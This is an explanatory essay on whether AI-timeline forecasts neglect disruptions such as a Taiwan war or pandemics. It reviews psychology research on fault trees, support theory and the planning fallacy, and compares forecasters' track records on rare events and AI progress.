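In a multiplied forecast, each step has to be necessary, so a war can appear only as something to avoid. In a conditional tree, the forecaster gives one probability of AI if the war happens and another if it doesn't, and can make the first higher. A tree would therefore have met the objection about events that speed AI up. Overlooking a second route to AGI when listing the steps also wouldn't have mattered, because the probability on each branch covers every route.

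A tree can also reveal that a forecast leaves out disruptions. The forecasts for the branches, weighted by how likely each branch is, must average to the unconditional forecast. Suppose someone gives AI a 60% chance by 2040. They also give it a 60% chance without a blockade and 30% with one, and think a blockade is 20% likely. Those branch forecasts average to 54%, so the original 60% was evidently a forecast for a world without a blockade.

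But choosing questions by their value of information can leave out many small risks, even when it is fairly likely that at least one of them will happen. Limiting interviews to events that are at least 10% likely has the same effect. In the case study, 24% of the interview questions concerned social, political or economic matters, compared with 33% on the websites, so the interviews didn't turn people's attention to background events of this kind. An analyst who uses a tree for AI timelines needs a branch for "any other disruption", even though it makes a poor forecasting question.

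The two methods also help people disagree in different ways. The LessWrong post *all forecasting is conditional forecasting* contrasts putting one's own probabilities into another person's decomposition with asking many people how different events would change the same forecast. It argues that correcting a flawed model is easier than building one. The debate over Allyn-Feuer and Sanders supports this, since critics could point to the war estimate or the missing booms and work out how much each one mattered. A list of branch probabilities shows which events a person cares about, but not necessarily why.

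Neither method guarantees good input probabilities, and psychologists have separately tested whether splitting up a question improves or distorts people's judgement. The second half of the 2043 paper is more useful for disruptions, as a list of risks to question one at a time. If a forecast assumes a stable world, adding a 30% risk of a derailing war lowers it by 18 percentage points when it starts at 60%, but by only about a third of a point when it starts at 1.1%.

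## Experiments on whether people leave disruptions out of their estimates

Going through a list of derailments, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did, improves a forecast only if the forecaster had overlooked some of them. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied whether people overlook possibilities that nobody mentions. They have mostly asked about cars that won't start, causes of death and students' assignments. None of the experiments below is about when AI will arrive.

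If someone's estimate of a risk rises after a prompt, they may have overlooked something before, or the prompt may have made a risk they had already counted seem bigger than it is. To tell which, researchers need a logical rule that the answers should satisfy or an outcome they can check.

### Causes missing from a list

Engineers use a diagram called a fault tree to sort the possible causes of a system's failure into branches. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used one for a car that won't start, with seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine trouble, vandalism, and "all other problems". Participants estimated what share of starting failures belonged to each branch. Some saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. Anyone who noticed that these were missing should have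 included those causes' share in "all other problems".

People with no special knowledge of cars who saw the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems" and 39% under the three branches missing from the shorter tree. Those who saw the shorter tree should therefore have put about 47% under "all other problems", but they put only 14% there. Experienced mechanics did better, but still made at most about half of the necessary adjustment.

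Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees*, tested three explanations: people may not think of the missing causes, may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the tree's origin seemed, and had people list causes and sort them into branches as separate tasks. They concluded that failing to think of the missing causes broadly threatens estimates of likelihood, and that confusion about the branches adds to the problem.

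An interviewer who asks what could prevent transformative AI by 2040 may offer a similar list, such as algorithms, chips, data and "anything else", with war and pandemics falling under "anything else". The people without special knowledge of cars made only about 16% of the adjustment they should have. A forecaster who did as badly with a 20% risk of disruption would count only about 3 percentage points of it, and would lower a stable-world forecast of 60% to 58% instead of 48%. The fraction for AI forecasters could be very different, since many of them read about the risk of war over Taiwan every week.

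Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a branch more weight when the tree showed it as two branches. Adding detail to the whole tree, or to some of its branches, had only small effects. People will therefore probably give a higher total for disruptions on a questionnaire with separate lines for war, pandemic and depression than on one with a single line, even if both cover the same events.

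### Naming the parts of an event

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a general explanation for such results. They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and not to the events themselves. Each description brings a certain amount of evidence to mind, which they called its support and wrote as s. The probability that someone gives to A rather than B is then

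P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Naming the parts of A can raise its support or leave it unchanged. If A consists of A₁ and A₂, which can't both happen, the theory assumes

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

On the left, a person judges A without hearing about its parts. In the middle, the person is told both parts but gives one probability. On the right, the person judges each part separately and someone else adds the probabilities.

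In one experiment, people gave an average probability of 58% that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause. When the researchers asked separately about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the average answers were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the average answer was 32% for the whole category, and the averages for its parts added up to 53%.

The effect also appears when people give only one answer. *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment* (Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai) describes an experiment by Rottenstreich and Tversky about a criminal trial. One group estimated the chance that the trial would "not result in a guilty verdict". Another estimated the chance that the jury would either acquit or fail to agree, which covers the same outcomes. The second group's median estimate was higher.

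Whether an AI forecast rises or falls depends on which outcome the interviewer spells out. Suppose that, for some forecaster, "AI arrives by 2040" has a support of 6 and "AI doesn't arrive by 2040" has a support of 4, so the forecaster answers 60%. If the interviewer adds "because research stalls, or because of a war, a pandemic, a depression or something else" to the second description, its support might rise to 6, and the answer would fall to 50%. If the interviewer then lists the ways AI could arrive, such as bigger models, better algorithms or a government crash programme, the first description's support might rise to 9, and the answer would return to 60%.

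Support theory offers two reasons why naming a part raises an estimate. The person may not have thought of it, as when someone thinking about verdicts forgets that jurors may disagree, or they may have thought of it but find it more prominent once it is named. The prompt corrects an oversight in the first case, but in the second it may push a reasonable estimate too high. The interviewer can't tell from the increase alone which has happened.

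Practical experience doesn't prevent this. In one experiment, 32 men with experience of planning searches for missing people estimated the probability that a missing person was outside the search area. Those who first considered five ways the person could have left the area gave a higher probability than those who first thought about scenarios inside it. A higher estimate could be useful if search planners usually give up on other areas too soon, but it could also send rescuers to the wrong place.

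### Examples that lower an estimate

Naming examples can also lower an estimate. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, varied how typical the named examples were. Naming typical examples made no difference, but naming untypical ones lowered the estimate. For instance, people gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" than to death from "a disease". The 1994 version of support theory can't account for this, because it assumes that naming a part never reduces support.

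Sloman and colleagues suggested that people interpret both kinds of description too narrowly. Someone who hears "a disease" thinks of common fatal ones, such as cancer and heart disease. Someone who hears "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" thinks mainly about those three, instead of adding them to the common ones. Untypical examples would therefore lower the estimate when they are weak and raise it when they are strong.

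Hadjichristidis and colleagues found that the variety of the examples in a question also affects people's estimates. In their pilot experiment, 86 Italians judged the probability of 12 events, such as a randomly chosen person going on holiday in a European country. One group saw similar examples, such as "Switzerland, Germany, Austria, or some other European country", another saw more varied ones, such as Portugal, Ireland and Austria, and a third saw none. The average estimate was highest with varied examples, lower with no examples and lowest with similar ones. Across four experiments with 1,115 people, varied examples produced higher estimates overall than similar ones, even though the researchers had matched the examples for how typical and how likely they were.

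In six studies reported in *Unpacking Unpacking*, Redden and Frederick (2011) found that spelling out an event's parts often made the event seem less likely, especially when the parts already came easily to mind. They argue that a longer description is harder to take in, and that people treat this difficulty as a sign that the event is unlikely.

A question about "a supervolcano, an asteroid strike or any other disruption" might therefore get a lower figure than one about "any disruption", because the respondent pictures volcanoes instead of wars. "A blockade of Taiwan, an invasion of Taiwan or any other disruption" could make people think only of Taiwan. War, pandemic and depression make a better list because they are varied and fairly typical. But if forecasters are already thinking of all three, the list may change nothing or lower their answers. An interviewer can't assume that naming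 disasters will make a forecast more pessimistic.

### Students who expected to finish on time

Researchers can compare predictions about everyday tasks with what happened. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 students who were finishing an honours thesis when they would submit it. The students who finished during the study had predicted an average of 34 days and took an average of 55. The students also gave a date assuming that "everything went as poorly as it possibly could", and fewer than half finished by that date.

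The researchers had 78 other students say their thoughts aloud while estimating when they would finish an assignment. In the 67 recordings clear enough to use, 71% of thoughts were about plans for doing the work, 7% were about past experience, and only 3% were about problems that might come up. On average, the students were 84% sure they would finish by the date they gave, but only 44% did.

Remembering past delays was not enough to change the predictions. In another experiment, 123 students had one or two weeks to complete a computer exercise and predicted when they would finish. Before predicting, some recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished. Others also worked out when they would finish if they followed their usual pattern, and described how that might happen. A control group predicted without any prompt.

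| Prompt | Predicted days | Actual days | Average error in either direction | Finished by predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 days | 29% |
| Recall past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 days | 38% |
| Recall them and connect them to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 days | 60% |

The full prompt made predictions right on average, but the typical prediction was as far from the truth as before, because some students were now too pessimistic while others remained too optimistic. Such a prompt would help a survey that only reports an average. It would help someone relying on a single forecaster much less, since it didn't help anyone tell which assignments would run late.

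Buehler and colleagues couldn't say whether their prompt had worked because it drew attention to past experience or because it produced a more pessimistic story. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000), in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, tested the effect of a pessimistic story alone. They had 78 students describe how they would complete an assignment if all went well, if all went badly, or realistically. The worst-case stories contained about six problems each, such as computer crashes and lost notes. The realistic stories contained one problem for every two stories and read much like the best-case ones. The students then predicted when they would finish. Those who had written worst-case stories gave much the same dates as everyone else. The predictions averaged about a day and a half before the deadline, but students finished, on average, right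 at the deadline.

Two more experiments tried other ways of getting students to take pessimistic stories into account. In one, students wrote three different stories, and only the date from the first, which was usually the most optimistic, helped predict their final answer. In the other, students wrote a best case and a worst case. The order made little difference, and their final dates were no different from those of students who had written neither. On average, students in this experiment finished 0.7 days before the deadline, which was closer to the worst case (0.4 days before) than to the best case (3.0 days before).

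Newby-Clark and colleagues tested whether the students had ignored the pessimistic stories because they seemed far-fetched. They assigned 98 students to write either an optimistic or a pessimistic story about completing their tax returns, and to make it either plausible or implausible. Students who wrote a plausible optimistic story predicted they would finish earlier than those who wrote an implausible one. With pessimistic stories, plausibility made no significant difference.

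### Predictions about other people

Most forecasters of transformative AI are predicting when other people will finish something. This makes them more like the observers in these studies than the participants who predicted their own completion times, and the two groups behaved very differently.

Newby-Clark and colleagues gave each of the tax stories to another student, who predicted when its writer had actually filed the return. Readers of optimistic stories predicted 22 days before the deadline on average, and readers of pessimistic ones predicted 6 days. The readers knew that the researchers had assigned each writer the kind of story to write, so the story was almost no evidence of the writer's real plans. Among the writers whose actual filing dates the researchers learned, those with pessimistic stories filed 13 days before the deadline, compared with the 6 days their readers had predicted,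 and those with optimistic stories filed 11 days before it, compared with a predicted 20.

Observers also tend to think of possible problems without much prompting. Buehler and colleagues asked 123 students to predict when someone else would complete the computer exercise. Between a third and three fifths of them mentioned possible problems, depending on what they had read about that person, whereas only a tenth of the people doing the exercise had mentioned any. The observers were too pessimistic, predicting 8.5 days on average when the actual average was 6.8.

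The students may have neglected setbacks partly because they wanted to finish early and believed they could handle any problem. Newby-Clark and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier experiment by Carroll, who had people imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 American presidential election. This changed people's forecasts even when they didn't want that candidate to win. AI forecasters have about as little control over a war as voters have over an election.

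The planning experiments are therefore weak evidence that AI forecasters ignore war. They may apply better to AI company employees predicting when their own next system will be ready. The fault-tree results are more relevant to outside forecasters, because people overlooked missing causes even though they had no stake in the car.

Applying the size of the students' error to AI forecasts would also be a mistake. The thesis writers took about 1.6 times as long as they predicted, but mostly because of ordinary delays, which are weak evidence about the chance of losing Taiwan's chip factories. Todd found that both experts and superforecasters have recently underestimated AI progress, so AI forecasts do not always err towards early dates.

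Large projects are a closer comparison in one respect, because outside events do delay them. Buehler and colleagues cite the railway that Canada promised British Columbia in 1871 and expected to complete within ten years. It took four years longer because of an economic depression and political changes. Montreal's stadium for the 1976 Olympics got its roof 13 years late, after economic problems, strikes and other delays. But these examples were chosen because they are famous failures, and the politicians behind such projects may have given optimistic dates on purpose to win approval.

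### Who writes the scenario

Whether a scenario makes people more or less sure of a forecast may depend on who wrote it. Newby-Clark and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and noticed that participants' confidence in their predictions tended to fall when they came up with alternative futures themselves, and to rise when researchers supplied the futures. A forecaster might find their own account of a chip shortage more convincing than one in a questionnaire.

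The effect on accuracy was less consistent. In the experiments they reviewed, considering alternative scenarios improved accuracy in one, reduced it in another, and made no difference in two more. They also mention the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, whose planners formally worked through many contingencies and reportedly did well in difficult markets. That took far more work than having someone write a paragraph, so it may succeed where a brief exercise fails, but one company's experience can't establish this.

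These results support asking forecasters in an AI timelines interview to describe a disruption in their own words before showing them any list. The tax experiment is another reason to do this, because readers put too much weight on a story they were given. An interviewer who gives forecasters a vivid account of a blockade could lower a forecast without good reason.

### Splitting the question and imagining failure

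Decomposition requires more of forecasters than a list does, because they must give a number for each part. MacGregor and Armstrong tested it in *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), in experiments with 280 people and 10 problems with known answers. Breaking a quantity into factors and multiplying the estimates improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it. In other cases, the results were often less accurate than a direct guess.

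A probability such as 60% isn't extreme in this sense, so these experiments don't show that splitting an AI forecast will make it more accurate. Splitting should help most when the forecaster knows more about a part than about the whole. The chance of a severe pandemic is a good part to estimate separately because historical records exist. The chance that a war over chips would delay AI beyond 2040 is a worse choice, since the forecaster has to guess both whether the war will happen and what effects it would have.

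Support theory suggests that people may overestimate the risk of disruption when it is split very finely. Suppose someone puts the overall chance of a disruption that stops AI by 2040 at 12%. Asked separately about five independent kinds, they might give each 4%, which combine to about 18%. The stable-world forecast of 60% would then fall to 49% instead of 53%. Asking for the overall figure as well would expose the conflict, though it wouldn't show which answer was better.

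Another technique, which managers call a "premortem", is to imagine that a plan has already failed and explain why. Its supporters often cite an experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, *Back to the Future* (1989). People who treated an outcome as certain gave longer explanations, with more specific events, than people who treated it as uncertain. The certainty seems to have mattered more than whether they placed the outcome in the past or the future.

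An interviewer could use the same idea by asking forecasters to suppose that it is 2045 and transformative AI has not arrived, and to explain why. This should bring up disruptions they would otherwise miss. But Mitchell and colleagues studied explanations, and longer explanations don't necessarily lead to more accurate probabilities. Explaining how an event could happen also tends to make people more convinced that it will. The interviewer can offset this by also asking the same forecasters to explain an arrival in 2032, and asking for a final probability only after both explanations.

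### Asking for dates or for probabilities

Asking for the answer in a different form can change a forecast even when the question names no disruption. In the AI Impacts survey, the 50% date was twice as far away when respondents gave probabilities instead of years, but nobody can yet check which answers were right.

*The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* compares two ways of asking for forecasts, using 36 questions and 1,147 participants over five surveys. In one format, people gave the values they thought a quantity had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below. In the other, they gave probabilities for five ranges chosen by the researchers. Answers in the first format measured a person's forecasting skill more consistently, so fewer questions were needed to identify good forecasters. But people made more errors in this format and showed more signs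 of misunderstanding it.

For AI timelines, the first format means asking for years and the second means asking for probabilities by fixed dates. Asking for years also causes a problem when disruptions could be permanent. A forecaster who thinks AI has only an 80% chance of ever arriving has no year to give for 90%, and may invent one or imagine a stable world without saying so. Asking for the chance by a fixed date avoids this, but it suggests which dates are reasonable.

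### Percentages and "1 in X"

The largest effect of wording in this literature comes from the survey on human extinction that Bouchard cited, in which the estimate fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey alongside its 2022 Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters estimated the risks of global catastrophe. The 5% was the median answer of 912 college graduates, who also gave a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI.

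In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample gave estimates in the form "1 in X" after reading ten examples of known probabilities. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). The median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million. The estimate for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, from 5% (1 in 20) to 1 in 15 million.

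Readers debated the cause in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One called the result strong evidence of anchoring, meaning people start from a number in front of them and don't move far enough away from it. This reader thought the effect worked in both directions, because a box for percentages draws people towards figures between 1 and 99. Another thought the rare examples were more likely to be responsible than the switch to odds. The first reader expected the effect to persist even with very few examples, since people usually hear odds for long shots such as lotteries and percentages for elections.

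The survey changed the answer format and the examples together, so it can't show which one affected the estimates. The reader who blamed the examples proposed a test with two groups. One would answer in percentages after seeing a rare event, lightning (0.0003%). The other would answer in odds after seeing common events, such as a die landing on 5 (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). If the rare examples matter more than the format, the percentage group should give lower estimates. To measure each effect separately, the researchers would also need a group that answers in percentages after common examples and one that answers in odds after rare examples.

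An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, said that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. The first reader agreed, but pointed out that even if asking for odds lowered superforecasters' estimates by a factor of only a thousand, that would make a massive difference to estimates of extinction risk.

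The employee also said that there had been little research on forecasting very small probabilities, and that the institute was working on this. A reader's comment on *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* supports using comparisons. A forecaster who can't say whether an event has a probability of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000 may still be able to say whether it is more likely than an event of known frequency. The reader also suggests giving more weight to people who handle small probabilities well.

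An AI timeline can be less sensitive to this problem than an estimate of extinction risk. Suppose a forecaster adjusts a stable-world probability of 60% only for the risk of an extinction-level event early enough to stop AI. A risk of 5% lowers the forecast to 57%, while a risk of 1 in 15 million leaves it at 60%. This three-point difference is smaller than most forecasters' uncertainty about AI itself.

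The errors become serious when a questionnaire lists many unlikely disasters and asks for a percentage for each. Someone who answers 2% for each of twelve disasters, because it looks like a small number, implies a combined risk of about 22% if the disasters are independent, which lowers a 60% forecast to 47%. If the right figure for each was 1 in 1,000, the forecast should have fallen only to 59%. Prompting can correct the neglect that Fischhoff and colleagues found, but it can also inflate small risks until they outweigh the forecaster's views about AI. A forecaster can guard against both errors by comparing each answer with how often similar events have happened.

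## Track records of experts and forecasters on rare events and AI

Forecasters who account for wars and pandemics need probabilities for them, and readers need some reason to trust those probabilities. The best-known estimates come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022.

### Catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity

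The tournament had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and the rest mainly experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks and other threats. Hadshar, who summarised the results with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But the same summary reports answers from 88 superforecasters, so the two numbers may be swapped.

Over four stages, participants made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their numbers. They could win money for accuracy and for persuading others, but few changed their minds. According to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the remaining experts may not be typical of their fields.

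The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. These are the superforecasters' median forecasts.

| Cause of the catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% |
| AI | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Natural or engineered pathogens | not asked | not asked | 1.8% |
| Any cause (a separate question) | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% |

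The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, about twice the superforecasters' figure.

The superforecasters' 3.85% chance of a catastrophe by 2050 is about 0.14% a year over a little more than 28 years. A forecaster might give transformative AI a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2040 in a stable world, with the same chance each year until it arrives. If every catastrophe of this size delayed AI until after 2040, the unconditional forecast would be 59.5%. The experts' 20% by 2100 is about 0.29% a year, which would lower the forecast from 60% to 59%.

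Even these reductions are slightly too large, because the figures for "any cause" include catastrophes that transformative AI causes after it has arrived.

The effect is small mainly because the threshold, the death of a tenth of humanity, is high. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population, so it wouldn't have counted. An invasion of Taiwan could destroy its chip factories while killing far fewer people than the threshold requires. A forecaster who uses the tournament's numbers as the whole risk of disruption will leave out the events most likely to affect AI timelines.

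### Taiwan, great-power war and pandemics

Estimates for smaller disruptions are higher but vary much more. The Manifold prices from the earlier post about Taiwan put the chance of a Chinese invasion at 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. If China hasn't invaded by the end of 2027, those prices imply a risk of about 10% a year in 2028 and 2029, roughly seventy times the superforecasters' rate for catastrophes.

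History alone suggests a much lower rate. China hasn't invaded Taiwan's main island in the 77 years since 1949. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, adds one imaginary year with an invasion and one without. That gives 1 in 79, or about 1.3% a year. The traders' estimate is eight times higher, presumably because they put more weight on China's recent military build-up than on the long peace, and they may be right to do so.

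Forecasters also disagree about how long the delay would be. The post on Taiwan cited estimates ranging from 20 months to about 15 years. The table applies both ends of that range to the forecaster who gives a 60% chance by 2040 in a stable world, assuming that the risk of invasion stays constant and that AI development stops completely during the delay.

| Risk of invasion | AI forecast with a 20-month delay | AI forecast with a 15-year delay |
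|---|---|---|
| 1.3% a year | 59% | 56% |
| 10% a year | 57% | 36% |

The forecast falls a long way only if war is likely and chip supply would take a long time to recover. A high risk of war barely changes the forecast if supply recovers quickly, and a long delay changes it by only a few points if war is unlikely. A forecaster should therefore spend as much effort estimating the length of the delay as the chance of war.

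The two world wars since 1900 give a rate of about 1.6% a year for wars between great powers. Adding the Korean War, in which American and Chinese troops fought each other, raises the rate to 2.4%. But no two great powers have fought a war on that scale since 1953, and nuclear weapons may have changed the odds, so the older wars may be a poor guide.

It is also unclear whether such a war would speed up or slow down AI. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, describes a later project with 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI risk. One of the questions that would most change the views of those worried about AI was whether at least two major powers would declare war by 2030 and fight for at least a year. Karger said they may expect a war to increase investment in AI, perhaps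 through a crash programme like the one that built the atomic bomb.

Pandemics are more frequent, but few would stop AI research. Tournament participants expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025). The Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2014 killed about 11,000 people and had no visible effect on AI. Even COVID-19, which killed millions, didn't stop OpenAI from publishing GPT-3, then its most capable language model, in May 2020.

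Two pandemics since 1900, the influenza of 1918 and COVID-19, each killed more than ten million people within a few years. That is a rate of about 1.6% a year. If one in ten such pandemics delayed AI by several years, pandemics would cause such a delay at a rate of about 0.16% a year. The tournament's questions about disease used thresholds of 10,000 deaths and a tenth of humanity, so the answers don't give the probability of a pandemic that would close chip factories for two years.

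Lowering the threshold can also make a question useless for this purpose. MIT Sloan describes a study in which experts judged 24 risks from AI, counting an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm. On current trends, they gave 18 risks more than a 10% chance of such an outcome. If the risks were independent, at least one catastrophe would be about 85% likely. But Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion of damage in 2005, and no one would expect a hurricane of that size to change the date of transformative AI. Using the 85% to discount an AI timeline forecast would therefore be a serious mistake.

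### Risks that grow with AI progress

The estimates so far mostly treat disruptions as if they were unrelated to AI. The ninth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey, which panelists answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026, compared some risks under slow and rapid AI progress. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the answers.

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. The institute again asked about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity within five years.

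| Median expert's chance of a catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

With rapid progress, the experts gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. The median expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one. Dividing the slow scenario's 2% risk from AI by 30% suggests a total risk of roughly 7%. In both scenarios, that leaves about 5 percentage points for catastrophes not caused by AI. The calculation is rough because it combines medians from different questions, but it suggests that experts expect the speed of AI progress to affect mainly the risk from AI.

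Some panelists doubted that anyone could separate AI catastrophes from non-AI ones, arguing that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it. Others treated nuclear war and other non-AI risks as substantial in their own right.

The tournament had found a similar pattern. Superforecasters had given a median 0.225% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. In a survey after the tournament ended, they raised the chance of extinction to 1%, assuming AGI would exist by 2070. Experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, as Hadshar reports. The comparison isn't exact, since the later question didn't name a cause of extinction.

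Most of the risk in LEAP's rapid scenario shouldn't be counted in an AI timeline, though. If AI can match the best people at nearly everything in 2030, transformative AI has arrived by most definitions, and a catastrophe in 2060 can't prevent it. Subtracting the 10% or 15% from a forecast for 2040 would include disasters that come too late to affect whether transformative AI arrives by then.

The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Experts put the chance at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Those who expected an early restriction thought AI was already dangerous enough, and cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model. The chance of a restriction also depends on AI progress.

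A restriction on release doesn't necessarily delay development, because a company that can't sell a model can still use it to build the next one. Shortly after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute didn't count this as a restriction on release, because the models had already been released.

If one in ten restrictions grew into a halt lasting several years, the risk of such a halt by 2030 would be 5%, nearly six times the superforecasters' 0.85% for a catastrophe over a similar period. The "one in ten" is an assumption. LEAP's question doesn't measure the real figure, so the institute would have to ask about restrictions on training or research, and how long they would last.

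A serious accident could also lead to a halt. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage. If such an event happens, the experts put the chance that it comes by 2035 at 50%, which implies an overall chance of about 31%. Some panelists expected such events to serve as warnings and lead to protective rules before a larger disaster.

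### Scores on the questions that have resolved

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to be statistically significant. A comparison group of educated members of the public was 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant.

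Both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The institute compared the probabilities each group had given to this result and to the scores AI reached on three benchmarks (standard tests of ability).

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Result on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
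| Result on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Result on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Participants overestimated progress in some other technologies. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did. The errors on AI therefore don't come from a general habit of expecting slow progress.

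Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The no-change rule did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, such as the use of a weapon. It would have done equally well on those questions if the true risk had been five times higher and the events still hadn't happened.

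In October 2026, Todd scored more recent forecasts, including some Todd had made as a LEAP panelist. Most panelists had expected AI to complete three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion by July. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 40% a year early and 94% by September.

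AI researchers made the largest miss. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median date for AI to solve an unsolved Millennium Prize-type mathematical problem was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of those problems in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. Todd had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that someone would have forecast well by taking what these leaders expected within six months and allowing six to 18 months for it. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth. This matters for forecasting transformative AI because most definitions require AI to do a large share of real work, and a test score doesn't show that it can.

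Todd's exercise is less systematic than the tournament. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and several concern closely related skills, so they are not independent evidence. But the forecasts from the tournament, the survey of researchers and the LEAP panel all erred in the same direction on AI's abilities.

### Why missing disruptions can't explain these errors

Forecasters who forget about wars and depressions will expect AI too early. Experts and superforecasters expected it too late, so forgetting disruptions can't explain their error. If they did forget them, they were even more pessimistic about AI itself than their forecasts suggest.

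Giving too much weight to disruptions can't be the main reason the superforecasters' forecasts were late, although it would have that effect. Superforecasters gave the four AI results an average probability of 9.7%, while experts gave them 24.6%. If the two groups had agreed about AI and differed only over disruptions, superforecasters would have had to expect disruptions to prevent about 60% of the advances that experts foresaw. They put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at under 1%. They may have thought smaller disruptions were more likely, but surely not likely enough to prevent that many advances.

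Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. If the superforecasters had assumed there would be no catastrophes, their forecast would still have been about 1%.

Company leaders' predictions came true late, which makes them the only group whose errors fit the idea that forecasters neglect disruptions. But ordinary delays explain this better, since no world war or collapse in chip production happened during the 18 months that Todd studied. Students in the planning experiments also finished their own work later than they predicted.

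Because the period was so quiet, the scores mostly measure how well people forecast AI in a fairly stable world, and are little evidence of how well anyone judged the risk of disruption. At a hazard of 2% a year, a disruption would have had only about a 3% chance of happening in 18 months, so a forecaster who ignored that risk would have scored nearly the same as one who accounted for it correctly.

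Disruptions need to be counted even though AI forecasts have been too late. The errors from underestimating progress and leaving out disruptions can cancel in a single number, such as the probability by 2040, but not in the whole curve. Correcting for underestimated progress moves the peak of the curve earlier, while counting disruptions adds probability to very late dates and to "never". Someone preparing for either a sudden arrival or a long delay needs both corrections.

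### Forecasts made in 1988 and 1997

Long-range forecasts are harder to check because few people recorded precise ones decades ago. Open Philanthropy found many past forecasts too vague to score easily, and noted that the data needed to score even the precise ones may no longer exist.

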